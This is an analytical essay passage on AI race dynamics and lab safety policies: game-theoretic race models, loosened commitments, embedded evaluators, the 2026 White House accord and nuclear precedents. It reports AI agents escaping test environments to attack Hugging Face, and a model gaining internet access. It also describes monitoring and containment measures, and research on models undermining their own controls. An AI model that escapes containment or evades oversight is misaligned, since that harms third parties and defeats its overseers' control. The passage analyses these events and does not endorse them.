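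Safety rules could help America stay ahead. California's law makes large developers report how they protect unreleased model weights, which should make theft harder. Chips that report their location would help stop smuggling. Alexander also thinks a small rule now might prevent a disaster that would lead frightened politicians to pass much harsher rules.

### Measurements that would settle the dispute

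Lennart Heim, a compute expert who studied the gap for RAND, told TIME that "the best metrics are the numbers we don't have". Estimates of the lead, whether in months or as compute ratios, leave out facts that labs know but don't publish.

The size of the American lead in months would be much clearer if American and Chinese testers ran the same private test questions on the same models and compared results. Neither government could then dismiss the tests as the other's work. Labs would also have to disclose when their best internal models first reached each level of performance, perhaps in confidence to an auditor.

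The most useful figure for estimating the effect of slowing down is the share of compute that each lab uses for research. Larsen and Dean want American labs to disclose this regularly and an independent auditor to check it. Chinese figures would be harder to get, but even a rough one would help, because under the 15 percent cap an American lab would be slightly slower than a Chinese rival that uses two-thirds of its compute for research and comfortably faster than one that uses a third. A lab could also test the square-root relation by giving similar research teams different amounts of compute and recording how quickly they improve a model.

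The hardest thing to measure is how much of China's progress comes from copying. If American labs thoroughly blocked distillation for six months and Chinese models kept improving at the same rate, that would suggest this kind of copying matters little. The current crackdown is close to that experiment, and Chinese models may be falling further behind. But Washington has tightened chip controls over the same months, so a longer lag in 2027 would not by itself show which measure caused it.

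## Does competition make developers less careful?

Slowing down may shrink America's lead, but going fast adds to the chance of a catastrophe. This extra chance was *r* in the inequality for the race argument. Part of it comes from having less time to study each model. Competition could increase it further if developers who are afraid of losing also cut tests short or release models they have doubts about.

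### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the model that most later work on AI races cites. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a level of capability and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

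A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Enmity can include lost profit, so it can be high even between companies that bear each other no ill will.

Suppose there are two teams, and each knows how capable the other is. The leader can then afford

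*s* = gap / enmity,

or complete safety if this comes to more than 1. With a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8, *s* is 0.25, so the chance of disaster is 75 percent.

The follower's choice explains the result. To overtake, it would have to cut its own safety below 0.05, leaving it less than a 5 percent chance of success. If it lets the leader win, it has a 25 percent chance of an outcome worth 0.2 to it, for an expected value of 0.05, so it is just willing to lose. If the leader took any more care, the follower would gamble on overtaking it. Halving the enmity to 0.4 raises the leader's safety to 0.5 and cuts the chance of disaster to 50 percent, though neither team has become more capable or learned anything about safety.

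This bears on Amodei's rule that America should slow down only as far as its lead allows. In the example, the leader gives up 0.25 for safety although it is only 0.2 ahead. The follower could overtake it but prefers a fairly careful win by its rival to a reckless one of its own. The leader has to stay within its lead, as Amodei's rule requires, only at an enmity of 1. The rule is therefore too strict if Beijing fears a disaster more than an American victory.

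More teams usually mean more danger, because the best two are likely to be closer in capability. Suppose enmity stays at 0.8 and each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 0.6. With two teams, the average gap between the best two is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 75 percent. With five, the average gap is 0.1 and the chance is 87.5 percent.

Knowing more about rivals can also raise the risk. If the same two teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, the chance of disaster is 62.5 percent, compared with 75 percent when they know both. A team without this information can't tell whether a small cut in safety would win the race, but a leader who sees a rival close behind has to cut deeply. Armstrong and colleagues also found exceptions. If each of the two teams knows only its own capability, the chance is about 78 percent, so telling them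 about each other would help slightly. Extra teams can also make this kind of race safer when capability counts for much more than risk-taking, because only weak teams take risks in it and a weak team seldom wins against many others.

### When a shared danger holds rivals back

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their level of safety once and can't respond to each other. Real labs can, and this changes the result. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances steadily, and whenever the leading firm's AI gets ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

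Suppose both firms' profits would grow 10 percent a year if they raced, and safety research moves half as fast as the firms can. If they slow to its pace, profits grow 5 percent a year without any danger. Both firms do better by holding back if racing carries a risk of disaster above about 5 percent a year. But each could gain more by getting ahead of the other, so they may still race. The two economists find that the firms always race if the risk is low. At a moderate risk they may race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other, and at a high enough risk they stop racing. A leader then moves some distance ahead of safety research and pauses until either the research or its rival catches up.

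A firm that can hide a new model for some months has more reason to stop holding back, because it can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Secrecy has the opposite effect in Armstrong and colleagues' model. The two results are compatible. Teams that choose only once use information about a rival to judge how much safety they must give up to win, while teams that can respond to each other can also use it to check that the other is still holding back.

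In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh add distrust, with each firm suspecting that the other might never stop, whatever the danger. Both race until disaster strikes if the suspicion is strong. When it is moderate, better monitoring can at first make matters worse, because each firm would rather wait to see its rival stop than stop first. Demis Hassabis and Amodei described a similar dilemma at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too, Hassabis said "I think so". Amodei said he would prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get.

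A lab may go too fast because it wants the prize for arriving first, or because it bears only part of the danger it creates. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates these motives. It considers three labs developing AI from the point where it automates machine-learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. Racing takes them 18 months and carries a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. If they followed a common rule that served their joint interest, they would take 69 months, with a risk of about 4 percent.

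Gan attributes 65 percent of the difference in risk to the prize, or 44 percent if the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75. But Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and set the strength of competition to make the labs race at that speed. The model therefore can't show that competition is why real labs hurry. It is more useful for comparing remedies. Making every lab spend a quarter of its compute on safety, five times the assumed share, would cut the risk only from 75 to about 54 percent if they kept racing. Gan expects little slowing from September's White House accord, because it requires audits but doesn't limit speed. A single lab that slows down also achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow only part of the way.

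*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) offers some evidence of how people behave in such a race. Pairs of volunteers chose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half and gave a larger immediate payoff. Each unsafe choice raised a player's risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. The results did not support the researchers' predictions that people would be more careful when the maximum was 90 percent than when it was 60, and that cautious people would choose safety more often.

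Fernández Domingos and Han also found that players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. Players who were behind took more risks than players who were ahead, though this result was weaker. The researchers hadn't planned these tests in advance, so the results need to be replicated before anyone relies on them. Everyone in the experiment was competing, so it can't show how careful the same people would have been without a rival. Each player also risked only a private loss, whereas an AI catastrophe would harm even the labs that had been careful.

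### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, committed it to reduce the risks of its own models to an acceptable level whatever other companies did, and to stop training more capable models if it couldn't. Anthropic dropped that promise on February 24, 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, consider this update the policy's most significant so far. Anthropic explained in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that if one developer paused while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It admitted that this hadn't happened yet.

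The version in force since July contains three commitments that depend on competitors. The first two concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost or that would dramatically speed up AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor soon will | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
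| All competitors that have such a model, or soon will, can make that argument themselves | To do at least as well as they do, and to delay if necessary |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

None of these covers a close race against a rival with weak safeguards, where Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing. Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts the least safety in close races, so Anthropic has made its weakest promise for what may be the most dangerous case. Anthropic could answer that a promise it would probably break is worth nothing. Mowshowitz partly agrees. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he describes the company as basically giving up on hard commitments, but thinks it better to do so openly than to break them quietly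 later.

Competition was only one reason for the change. Anthropic (2026) also wrote that its tests often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that politics had turned against regulation, and that no company could meet the highest safety requirements alone. One of those requirements was security against theft by the most capable states, which a lab with no rivals would also have struggled to provide. But Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* quotes a company statement citing "heightened competition", and Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". By the company's own account, then, rivalry helped to loosen a promise about future models, though the company kept the safeguards it already applied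 to existing ones.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, includes a similar exception. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a model with dangerous abilities and without comparable safeguards, it may lower its requirements for that kind of danger. It must first judge that lowering them wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, remain more protective than the other developer, and share information to prove that it is.

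Under these conditions, two labs with this clause can't lower each other's standards, because neither may go below the other's. A careless third lab could still lead both to lower their standards almost to its own. The condition on overall risk is also weaker than it sounds, because once a dangerous model is freely available, a second one may add little risk.

Labs have also tightened their policies under competition. On September 28, 2026, after a summer of incidents, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that labs should have to document their safety arguments before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Such a requirement could delay a model during training, whereas most earlier safeguards applied at release.

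### Shorter tests and outside ratings

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models, compared with several months for earlier ones. The newspaper linked this to pressure to release models quickly and keep a competitive edge. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. Both explanations could be true, and the shorter testing time alone isn't enough to judge between them. An automated test that takes a week may find as much as one that used to take a month, but people who test a model by hand discover some abilities only after long practice with it.

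Anthropic's testing schedule is another ambiguous case. In October 2024 the company doubled the longest interval between full assessments from three months of accumulated improvements to six. It said the shorter interval had forced its teams to test frequently instead of testing thoroughly and improving their methods. That is a sensible reason, and a lab without competitors might have done the same. But models improve much faster now than in 2024, so six months of improvements covers far more change.

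Outside ratings are weak evidence about the effect of rivalry. The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that organised the 2023 pause letter, graded eight AI companies in December 2025 and gave none of them more than a C+. In the same month, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), of the research group SaferAI, used 65 criteria to assess the commitments in twelve companies' safety frameworks, which lawmakers are starting to rely on. Both ratings predate Anthropic's new policy and the incidents of 2026. All the rated companies also had competitors, so a low grade could reflect competition, inexperience or the difficulty of the problem. Applying the same 65 criteria to each successive version of a company's policy would at least show whether its promises were getting weaker.

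### What haste had to do with the 2026 incidents

The attacks that alarmed Amodei came from OpenAI agents that escaped their test environments in the summer of 2026. Their targets included Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed incidents, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Amodei wrote that incidents elsewhere in the industry were less severe than OpenAI's.

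The best evidence of haste is how much OpenAI was able to improve its safeguards afterwards. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI says it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not monitored every training run and test in which models used tools. Within weeks of the attack, it required much wider monitoring and stronger barriers between its models and the internet. The monitoring uses about 20 percent as much compute as the work it covers, and a competitor that skips it can use that compute for research. A lab under less pressure might have set aside this compute before anything went wrong.

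Other facts have little to do with rivalry. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the models were running with reduced safeguards so that the company could measure the full extent of their cyber abilities. Careful labs have to run such tests. OpenAI had also set up controls to isolate the models, but these controls failed. A lab with no competitors could have made the same mistake with a new kind of AI. Similar incidents at several labs don't settle whether competition was the cause, because the labs share a market and also a poor understanding of how such agents behave.

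Competition can also raise the risk without making anyone less careful. OpenAI wrote most of its original *Preparedness Framework* in December 2023, eWeek reports, and by August 2026 it considered the document obsolete for models that can hack on their own. When rivalry speeds up progress, safety rules go out of date sooner, even at a lab that takes as much care over each model as before. The lab would need to revise its rules faster or build its models more slowly, not just test them for longer.

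### OpenAI stops twice

OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face attack shows that a lab can pause work while its rivals continue. It immediately stopped running frontier models in research wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and it put its largest planned run on hold. On August 18, it said the new security measures had brought "great cost and delays".

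According to the company's account in *Managing frontier AI risk*, it stopped again on September 20, pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 after a research model gained limited access to the internet. At the end of September it also cancelled the release of a new model over safety concerns, one of the setbacks Parrack lists. It released GPT-6.2 Astra, its current flagship, in mid-November.

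This is good evidence against the strongest form of premise 4, that no lab can slow down alone. Early in 2026, Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind were suggesting that no single company could slow down without help from regulators. Within months, OpenAI had slowed down twice, though no law required it to.

But both pauses followed incidents that had already embarrassed the company and exposed it to lawsuits. Stopping may have been good business by then, so the pauses don't show that a lab would stop before anything had gone wrong. OpenAI came closer to doing that with Astra. On August 7, the company concluded from preliminary evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. It then extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools and kept many training and testing jobs paused until they met a stricter security standard.

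The pauses were also short, the first lasting two weeks and the second eleven days. A lab that can stop for that long may still be unable to stop for six months, because its customers could move elsewhere in that time.

OpenAI's rivals didn't immediately follow its pause. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Anthropic said in August it did not need to slow down. Three weeks later Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down, and Anthropic has since begun its 14-day wait. This fits Gan's expectation that rivals slow only part of the way, though Amodei cited the incident at OpenAI as one of his reasons, not OpenAI's pause. By the end of November, OpenAI was saying that the pause had hurt it competitively and that a lab that holds back alone can fall behind, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable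 AI* (2026).

### Pressure from other labs and pressure from China

The exceptions in Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies concern other developers in general, and neither mentions China. This makes sense because American labs compete much more closely with each other than with Chinese labs. When OpenAI paused in August, a customer could switch to Anthropic the same day and get a model about as good. Chinese labs, about seven months behind, could compete on price but usually not on capability.

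In Armstrong and colleagues' formula, the nearer rival can matter more even if the leader dislikes it less. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an American lab leads another American lab by 0.05, with an enmity of 0.3 between them, and leads a Chinese lab by 0.3, with an enmity of 0.9. The leader would choose a safety level of about 0.17 if the American lab were its only rival, and about 0.33 if the Chinese lab were. An agreement among American labs could therefore make the leader more careful even if nothing changed in China. But the leader still couldn't go far above 0.33 without tempting the Chinese lab to gamble.

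Amodei accepts much of this. He blames commercial incentives for the "race to the bottom", and his plan separates coordination between labs from coordination between states. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman also treat commercial and national competition separately. They view commercial competition more favorably, saying it drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. Anyone who agrees with them will want common limits on the danger rather than a merger of the labs. Armstrong and colleagues, however, recommend encouraging teams to merge.

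China's influence on American safety practice is mostly indirect. Hyams calls the need to beat China the new "go-to argument" against guardrails. When Anthropic loosened its policy, it wrote that governments had shifted towards "prioritizing AI competitiveness and economic growth". If fear of China, which is seven months behind, persuades Congress not to set binding rules for all the labs, it can leave each American lab under pressure from competitors only weeks behind.

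China could put more direct pressure on the labs if it caught up. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe find in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that a lagging state that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, doesn't use a risky technology until it catches up with the leader.

### Evidence that rivalry caused a cut in safety

To show that competition made a lab less careful, an investigator would need to know what the lab would have done without it. Internal records would help most. A message in which a manager cancels a planned test because a competitor has just announced a model would be close to proof. Such messages can become public through court cases, as the emails of OpenAI's founders did. Labs could also give them to embedded evaluators.

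Testing times could suggest that competition shortens testing even if nobody recorded a reason. Suppose a lab tests its models for six weeks on average, but for only three when a rival has released a better one in the previous month. If the models are equally risky and the lab runs the same automated tests on all of them, rivalry is the likely cause. An investigator would also have to count the hours people spent probing each model, because a lab that doubled its team could halve the calendar time without testing less.

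OpenAI has also promised to announce when it uses its exception to lower safeguards because of a rival. An announcement would show that competition had made the company less careful with that model, but the lack of one would be much weaker evidence that it hadn't, because a lab can become less thorough without formally changing its requirements.

A law such as the compulsory waiting period that Amodei proposes might give the best evidence of whether competition makes labs less careful. If labs used the wait to test their models for longer, that would suggest rivalry had been keeping the tests short. If they waited without testing more, the more likely reason for the short tests would be the cost of testing or the labs' belief that they already do enough.

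## Does the leader set the norms?

If competition can push safety standards down, a careful leader might be able to push them up. Amodei's race to the top depends on this, and so does Anthropic's expectation that the country with the best AI will shape the rules for everyone's. A leader could influence others in at least five ways:

- Imitation. Rivals copy a practice because a company they respect follows it, or because refusing would look bad.
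- Demand. Customers and recruits ask other companies for what the leader offers.
- Technical standards. Auditors and standards bodies adopt the leader's methods.
- Conditions on access. Whoever owns scarce chips or models decides what buyers must do to get them.
- A seat at the table. Officials consult the leader before they write laws or treaties.

Companies and countries that are behind can use most of these too, so a norm's spread supports the argument only if it spread because its author was ahead.

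### How safety policies spread

Anthropic published its first safety policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December. Sixteen companies promised similar documents at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Twelve of the twenty had published one by late 2025. Each document explains how the company will test its models for severe risks and what security and safeguards it will use against them.

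Labs clearly imitate each other, but in this case they imitated Anthropic rather than the leader. In September 2023 OpenAI had the best model, GPT-4, and Anthropic was a smaller company some way behind. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* credits METR, a nonprofit that doesn't build frontier models, with first proposing such policies.

The practice also spread unevenly. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six companies that had made the Seoul promise but published no framework. Three are Chinese (01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu), and another is France's Mistral. Zhipu reached the top of a coding ranking without a framework.

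Labs that watch each other may pick up looser norms as easily as stricter ones. OpenAI adopted its exception for careless rivals ten months before Anthropic made some of its own promises depend on what competitors do, though there is no evidence that Anthropic copied OpenAI.

### Evaluators inside the labs

Embedded evaluators are a better test of whether the leader sets the norms, because Anthropic was at or near the front when it took up the idea. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for them. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. The Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, so such tests could not have caught it.

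On September 12, Altman matched Amodei's promise to give evaluators "employee-like access". Anthropic announced on October 15, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a METR team had started work. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the company can't veto what the team publishes. Anthropic can, however, require redactions of some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

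A month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has a specific task. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an investigation of whether models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

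| | METR at Anthropic | The assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six people | Six from Apollo for four months; a Transluce team for six weeks |
| Access | Like an employee's, with company equipment, a workspace and internal tools | Whatever the agreed task needs, such as unfinished models, source code and monitoring records |
| Publication | No company veto, but Anthropic can require some redactions | Assessors publish, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

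Access to staff is the most contentious point. Apollo can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, points out that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages, and that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees at all. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for this work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

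Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes a further restriction, that Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that the company had skipped a test, and Apollo had no records to prove it, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and how this limits Apollo's conclusions. Mowshowitz is glad the programme exists, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but concludes that it doesn't keep Altman's promise.

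Anthropic could also redact any non-public information from METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), though METR could tell readers whether the company had done so and whether any findings depended on the redacted material. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

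That disagreement partly answers Gyges (2026), who argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to the company, partly because it works from a research centre shared with some lab staff. It doesn't answer his other complaint, that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has over it. METR can report that a threshold may have been crossed, but it can't stop a training run.

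The redactions have already caused a dispute. Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the full version of a METR report on how far AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic refused because the redacted passages could help other developers go faster. In his letter of December 4, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Byrne (2026) asks for a confidential copy instead and writes that Anthropic's reasoning reinforces concerns that labs put competition ahead of public safety. Anthropic has a point, because a leaked method for automating research would speed up the race. But the same passages may be what a government most needs to judge how fast the race is going.

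Secrecy also makes the practice harder to copy. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that safety standards can't develop out of opaque judgements, and that companies don't yet make structured claims about risk that an auditor could verify. If another lab can't see why METR reached a conclusion, it can copy the arrangement but can't tell what standard of proof METR applied.

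Anthropic admits in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there are no agreed rules for what evaluators should see or report, and no settled way to fund them. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in the field over five years. That could give Anthropic a large say in how the profession develops, though more because of its money than its latest model's rank.

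OpenAI copied Anthropic's promise almost at once and adopted a narrower version of the practice two months later. It had reasons besides Anthropic's example, including its own agents' attack on Hugging Face. When it announced its assessors, it presented them as fulfilling a different commitment it had made at the White House.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses his new name for AI in general. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Zuckerberg, Musk, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and, for OpenAI, its president Greg Brockman. Their two-page text asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control:

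1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and that keep it from breaking into computer systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that also assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that oversees this work and receives the auditors' reports.

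The accord creates no legal duties, but it acknowledges that laws might eventually make sense. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force, though Trump favoured self-policing.

Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, notes that the six companies already followed several of the accord's practices and that such guardrails sometimes fail, as OpenAI's did before the Hugging Face attack.

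The accord got Meta and xAI to accept outside audits in principle, along with labs that had already promised more. It also gave OpenAI a public reason to bring in assessors. However, none of its four layers requires a company to publish an auditor's findings or delay a model that fails. A company could comply by hiring a lenient auditor and filing the report with its board. OpenAI's four assessors go well beyond that but still fall short of what Altman promised. The accord therefore raised the minimum but also gave labs an easier standard to measure themselves against.

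The signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, so the leading companies will help decide what their own audits cover. They won't be the only ones to decide. Deutscher mentions AIUC, a start-up that published its own framework for AI safety audits in 2025 after consulting several AI companies and more than 250 executives of large American firms. AIUC has no frontier model, but if enough of those firms refuse to buy AI that hasn't passed an audit under its framework, the labs will have to take the framework seriously.

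### Rules from Brussels and Sacramento

Europe has no lab at the frontier, yet OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy both California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice, which sets out how developers can comply with the EU's AI Act. Parts of the framework follow the laws closely. For example, it uses the thresholds in California's law to define a severe harm, which is a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage.

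The European influence is easiest to see in what OpenAI says about manipulation. In April 2025 the company removed persuasion from the dangers tracked in its main safety policy. The EU code, published that July, names harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers must assess, so OpenAI's governance framework covers it. But the code has not produced much of a test for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing before it.

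The EU can do this because labs want to sell to its 450 million people. A lab could withhold its models instead, as Meta did with some of its models in 2024, citing uncertainty about regulation. The threat to withhold a model is more serious if the model is much better than anything else Europeans can get, so a large lead would help a lab resist rules as well as write them. California has more power over the labs than Brussels does, because most of the leading ones are based there.

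Europe also built on existing practice. Its code requires each developer of the most capable models to write a safety framework, much like the ones labs had been publishing since 2023. A nonprofit proposed this kind of framework, a lab that was not in the lead tried it first, and governments then made it compulsory.

### American exports and Chinese open models

America is the state best able to impose conditions, because other countries want its chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to do this with its "diffusion framework", which sorted countries into tiers and limited how many advanced chips those in the middle tier could buy unless the buyers met American security requirements. Trump repealed the framework. Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, complained that the framework had stopped exports and put countries like India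 in "a supposed second tier".

The Trump administration now promotes American AI to its allies as a route to "sovereign" technology. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) pairs this offer with a rejection of global governance. Washington still restricts chip exports to keep chips from China, but it is using its lead mainly to win customers, and it asks little of them about safety. Anthropic argues that a lead would let democracies write the rules, but this depends on the leading government wanting to write them.

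China leads the United States in one important market, open models. Researchers from MIT and Hugging Face found that Chinese developers accounted for about 17 percent of open-model downloads in the year to August 2025, and American developers for just under 16 percent. Leavy's figure of three billion Qwen downloads in six months suggests that its reach has grown since. Downloads are a poor guide to how many people use a model, because one developer's software may download it many times and an app with a million users may need only one download.

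America was far ahead in finished products. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users of ChatGPT in October 2025. Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that DeepSeek had 89 percent of the market in China, 56 percent in Belarus, 49 percent in Cuba and 43 percent in Russia, but little in North America and most of Europe. OpenAI and Anthropic don't officially serve any of those four countries, so DeepSeek did best where its main competitors were absent. Microsoft also found that DeepSeek was used two to four times as much in Africa, where a free product matters more, as in other regions.

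Adoption spreads a maker's defaults, such as what a chatbot refuses to discuss, to everybody who doesn't change them. The maker has much less control over users who do change them, as Perplexity showed when it trained the censorship out of R1. An American company that sells access to a closed model can change the model's behaviour or cut off a customer, but Alibaba can't do either to someone who has already downloaded Qwen. Open release therefore makes China's models more popular, but their makers give up the power to enforce terms.

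Declarations between governments offer some support for the view that the leader shapes norms. The Bletchley Declaration, issued at a summit Britain hosted in 2023, had 28 signatories and focused heavily on safety. MeriTalk reports that the New Delhi Declaration of February 2026 instead praised "industry-led voluntary measures", in line with the Trump administration's views. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reports that 86 countries, including America and China, endorsed the declaration, which contained no concrete commitments.

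But a text without commitments is the easiest kind for a leader to get. Most of the labs are in America, so rules on frontier AI would achieve little without it, and other countries have to accept what it will sign. This gives America something like a veto, which is not enough to get 86 countries to do something they would rather not do.

China is seeking influence differently, by offering other governments help with AI. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes a 2026 governance meeting that drew more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, meaning help with acquiring and using AI, while most other groups put safety first. The United States took part only at working level. China's free models and its proposed World AI Cooperation Organization address what those governments asked for,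 and China can offer both while in second place in AI. It is unclear whether those governments will accept Chinese rules in return, and so far China has mostly proposed principles.

### What the first nuclear power could set

In June 1946 the United States, which had the world's only atomic bombs, proposed a plan to control them. Its representative, Bernard Baruch, called for an international authority that would own or manage the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry and inspect every country. No state would be able to veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto.

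Ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission backed the plan at the end of that year, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further because it couldn't work without Soviet consent. The United States had a monopoly on the bomb and most of the votes, but it still couldn't set the terms for the Soviet Union, which tested its own bomb in August 1949.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, opened for signature in 1968, did much better. By then five countries had the bomb. Ireland, which had none, had campaigned for such a treaty since 1958, and the United States and the Soviet Union wrote the main draft together. The two leaders got very favourable terms, since the treaty let countries that had tested a weapon before 1967 keep theirs and barred all other members from getting one. In return, the others got a right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of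 disarmament talks. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined.

America had more success attaching conditions to its nuclear exports. From the 1950s it offered reactors and fuel to countries that promised to use them peacefully and, increasingly, accepted inspections. This gave it influence for as long as buyers needed more fuel and no other seller offered easier terms. The conditions didn't stop India from making the plutonium for its 1974 explosion in a Canadian-supplied reactor that used American heavy water. Afterwards the main suppliers agreed on common rules so that buyers couldn't simply go to the least demanding seller.

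AI chips resemble nuclear reactors and fuel because a country that wants to stay near the frontier has to keep buying them. Model weights are closer to a bomb design, which nobody can take back once others have it.

### Which channels need a lead

Conditions on access depend on a lead more than any other channel. Let *v* be what the leader's product is worth to a buyer, *a* what the best alternative without conditions is worth, and *c* what the conditions cost the buyer. The buyer accepts only if

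*c* < *v* − *a*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that American chips are worth 100 to a country and Huawei's are worth 40. America can then impose conditions that reduce the value of its chips to the buyer by up to 60 before Huawei's become the better choice. If an American model is worth 100 and a free Chinese one 90, the limit is 10. America could therefore ask a lot of countries that buy its chips but little of those that use its models, and selling Nvidia's chips without conditions wastes most of its bargaining power.

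A country or company can get a place in negotiations over norms without being the leader, as long as the other parties need its cooperation. The Soviet Union had a place in 1946 without a bomb, and the EU has one because of its market. Being a leading lab helps a company get invited to the White House, but at least five of the six companies at the signing didn't have the best model.

Imitation and demand don't depend on a lab being in first place, as Anthropic's 2023 policy and METR's part in it show. Rivals probably do pay more attention, though, to a lab they have to compete with than to one they can ignore. Amodei's story about recruits applies to any lab where talented people want to work. Technical standards tend to come from whoever does the work of writing them. OpenAI's framework draws on ISO 42001, a standard from an international body in which each member country has one vote.

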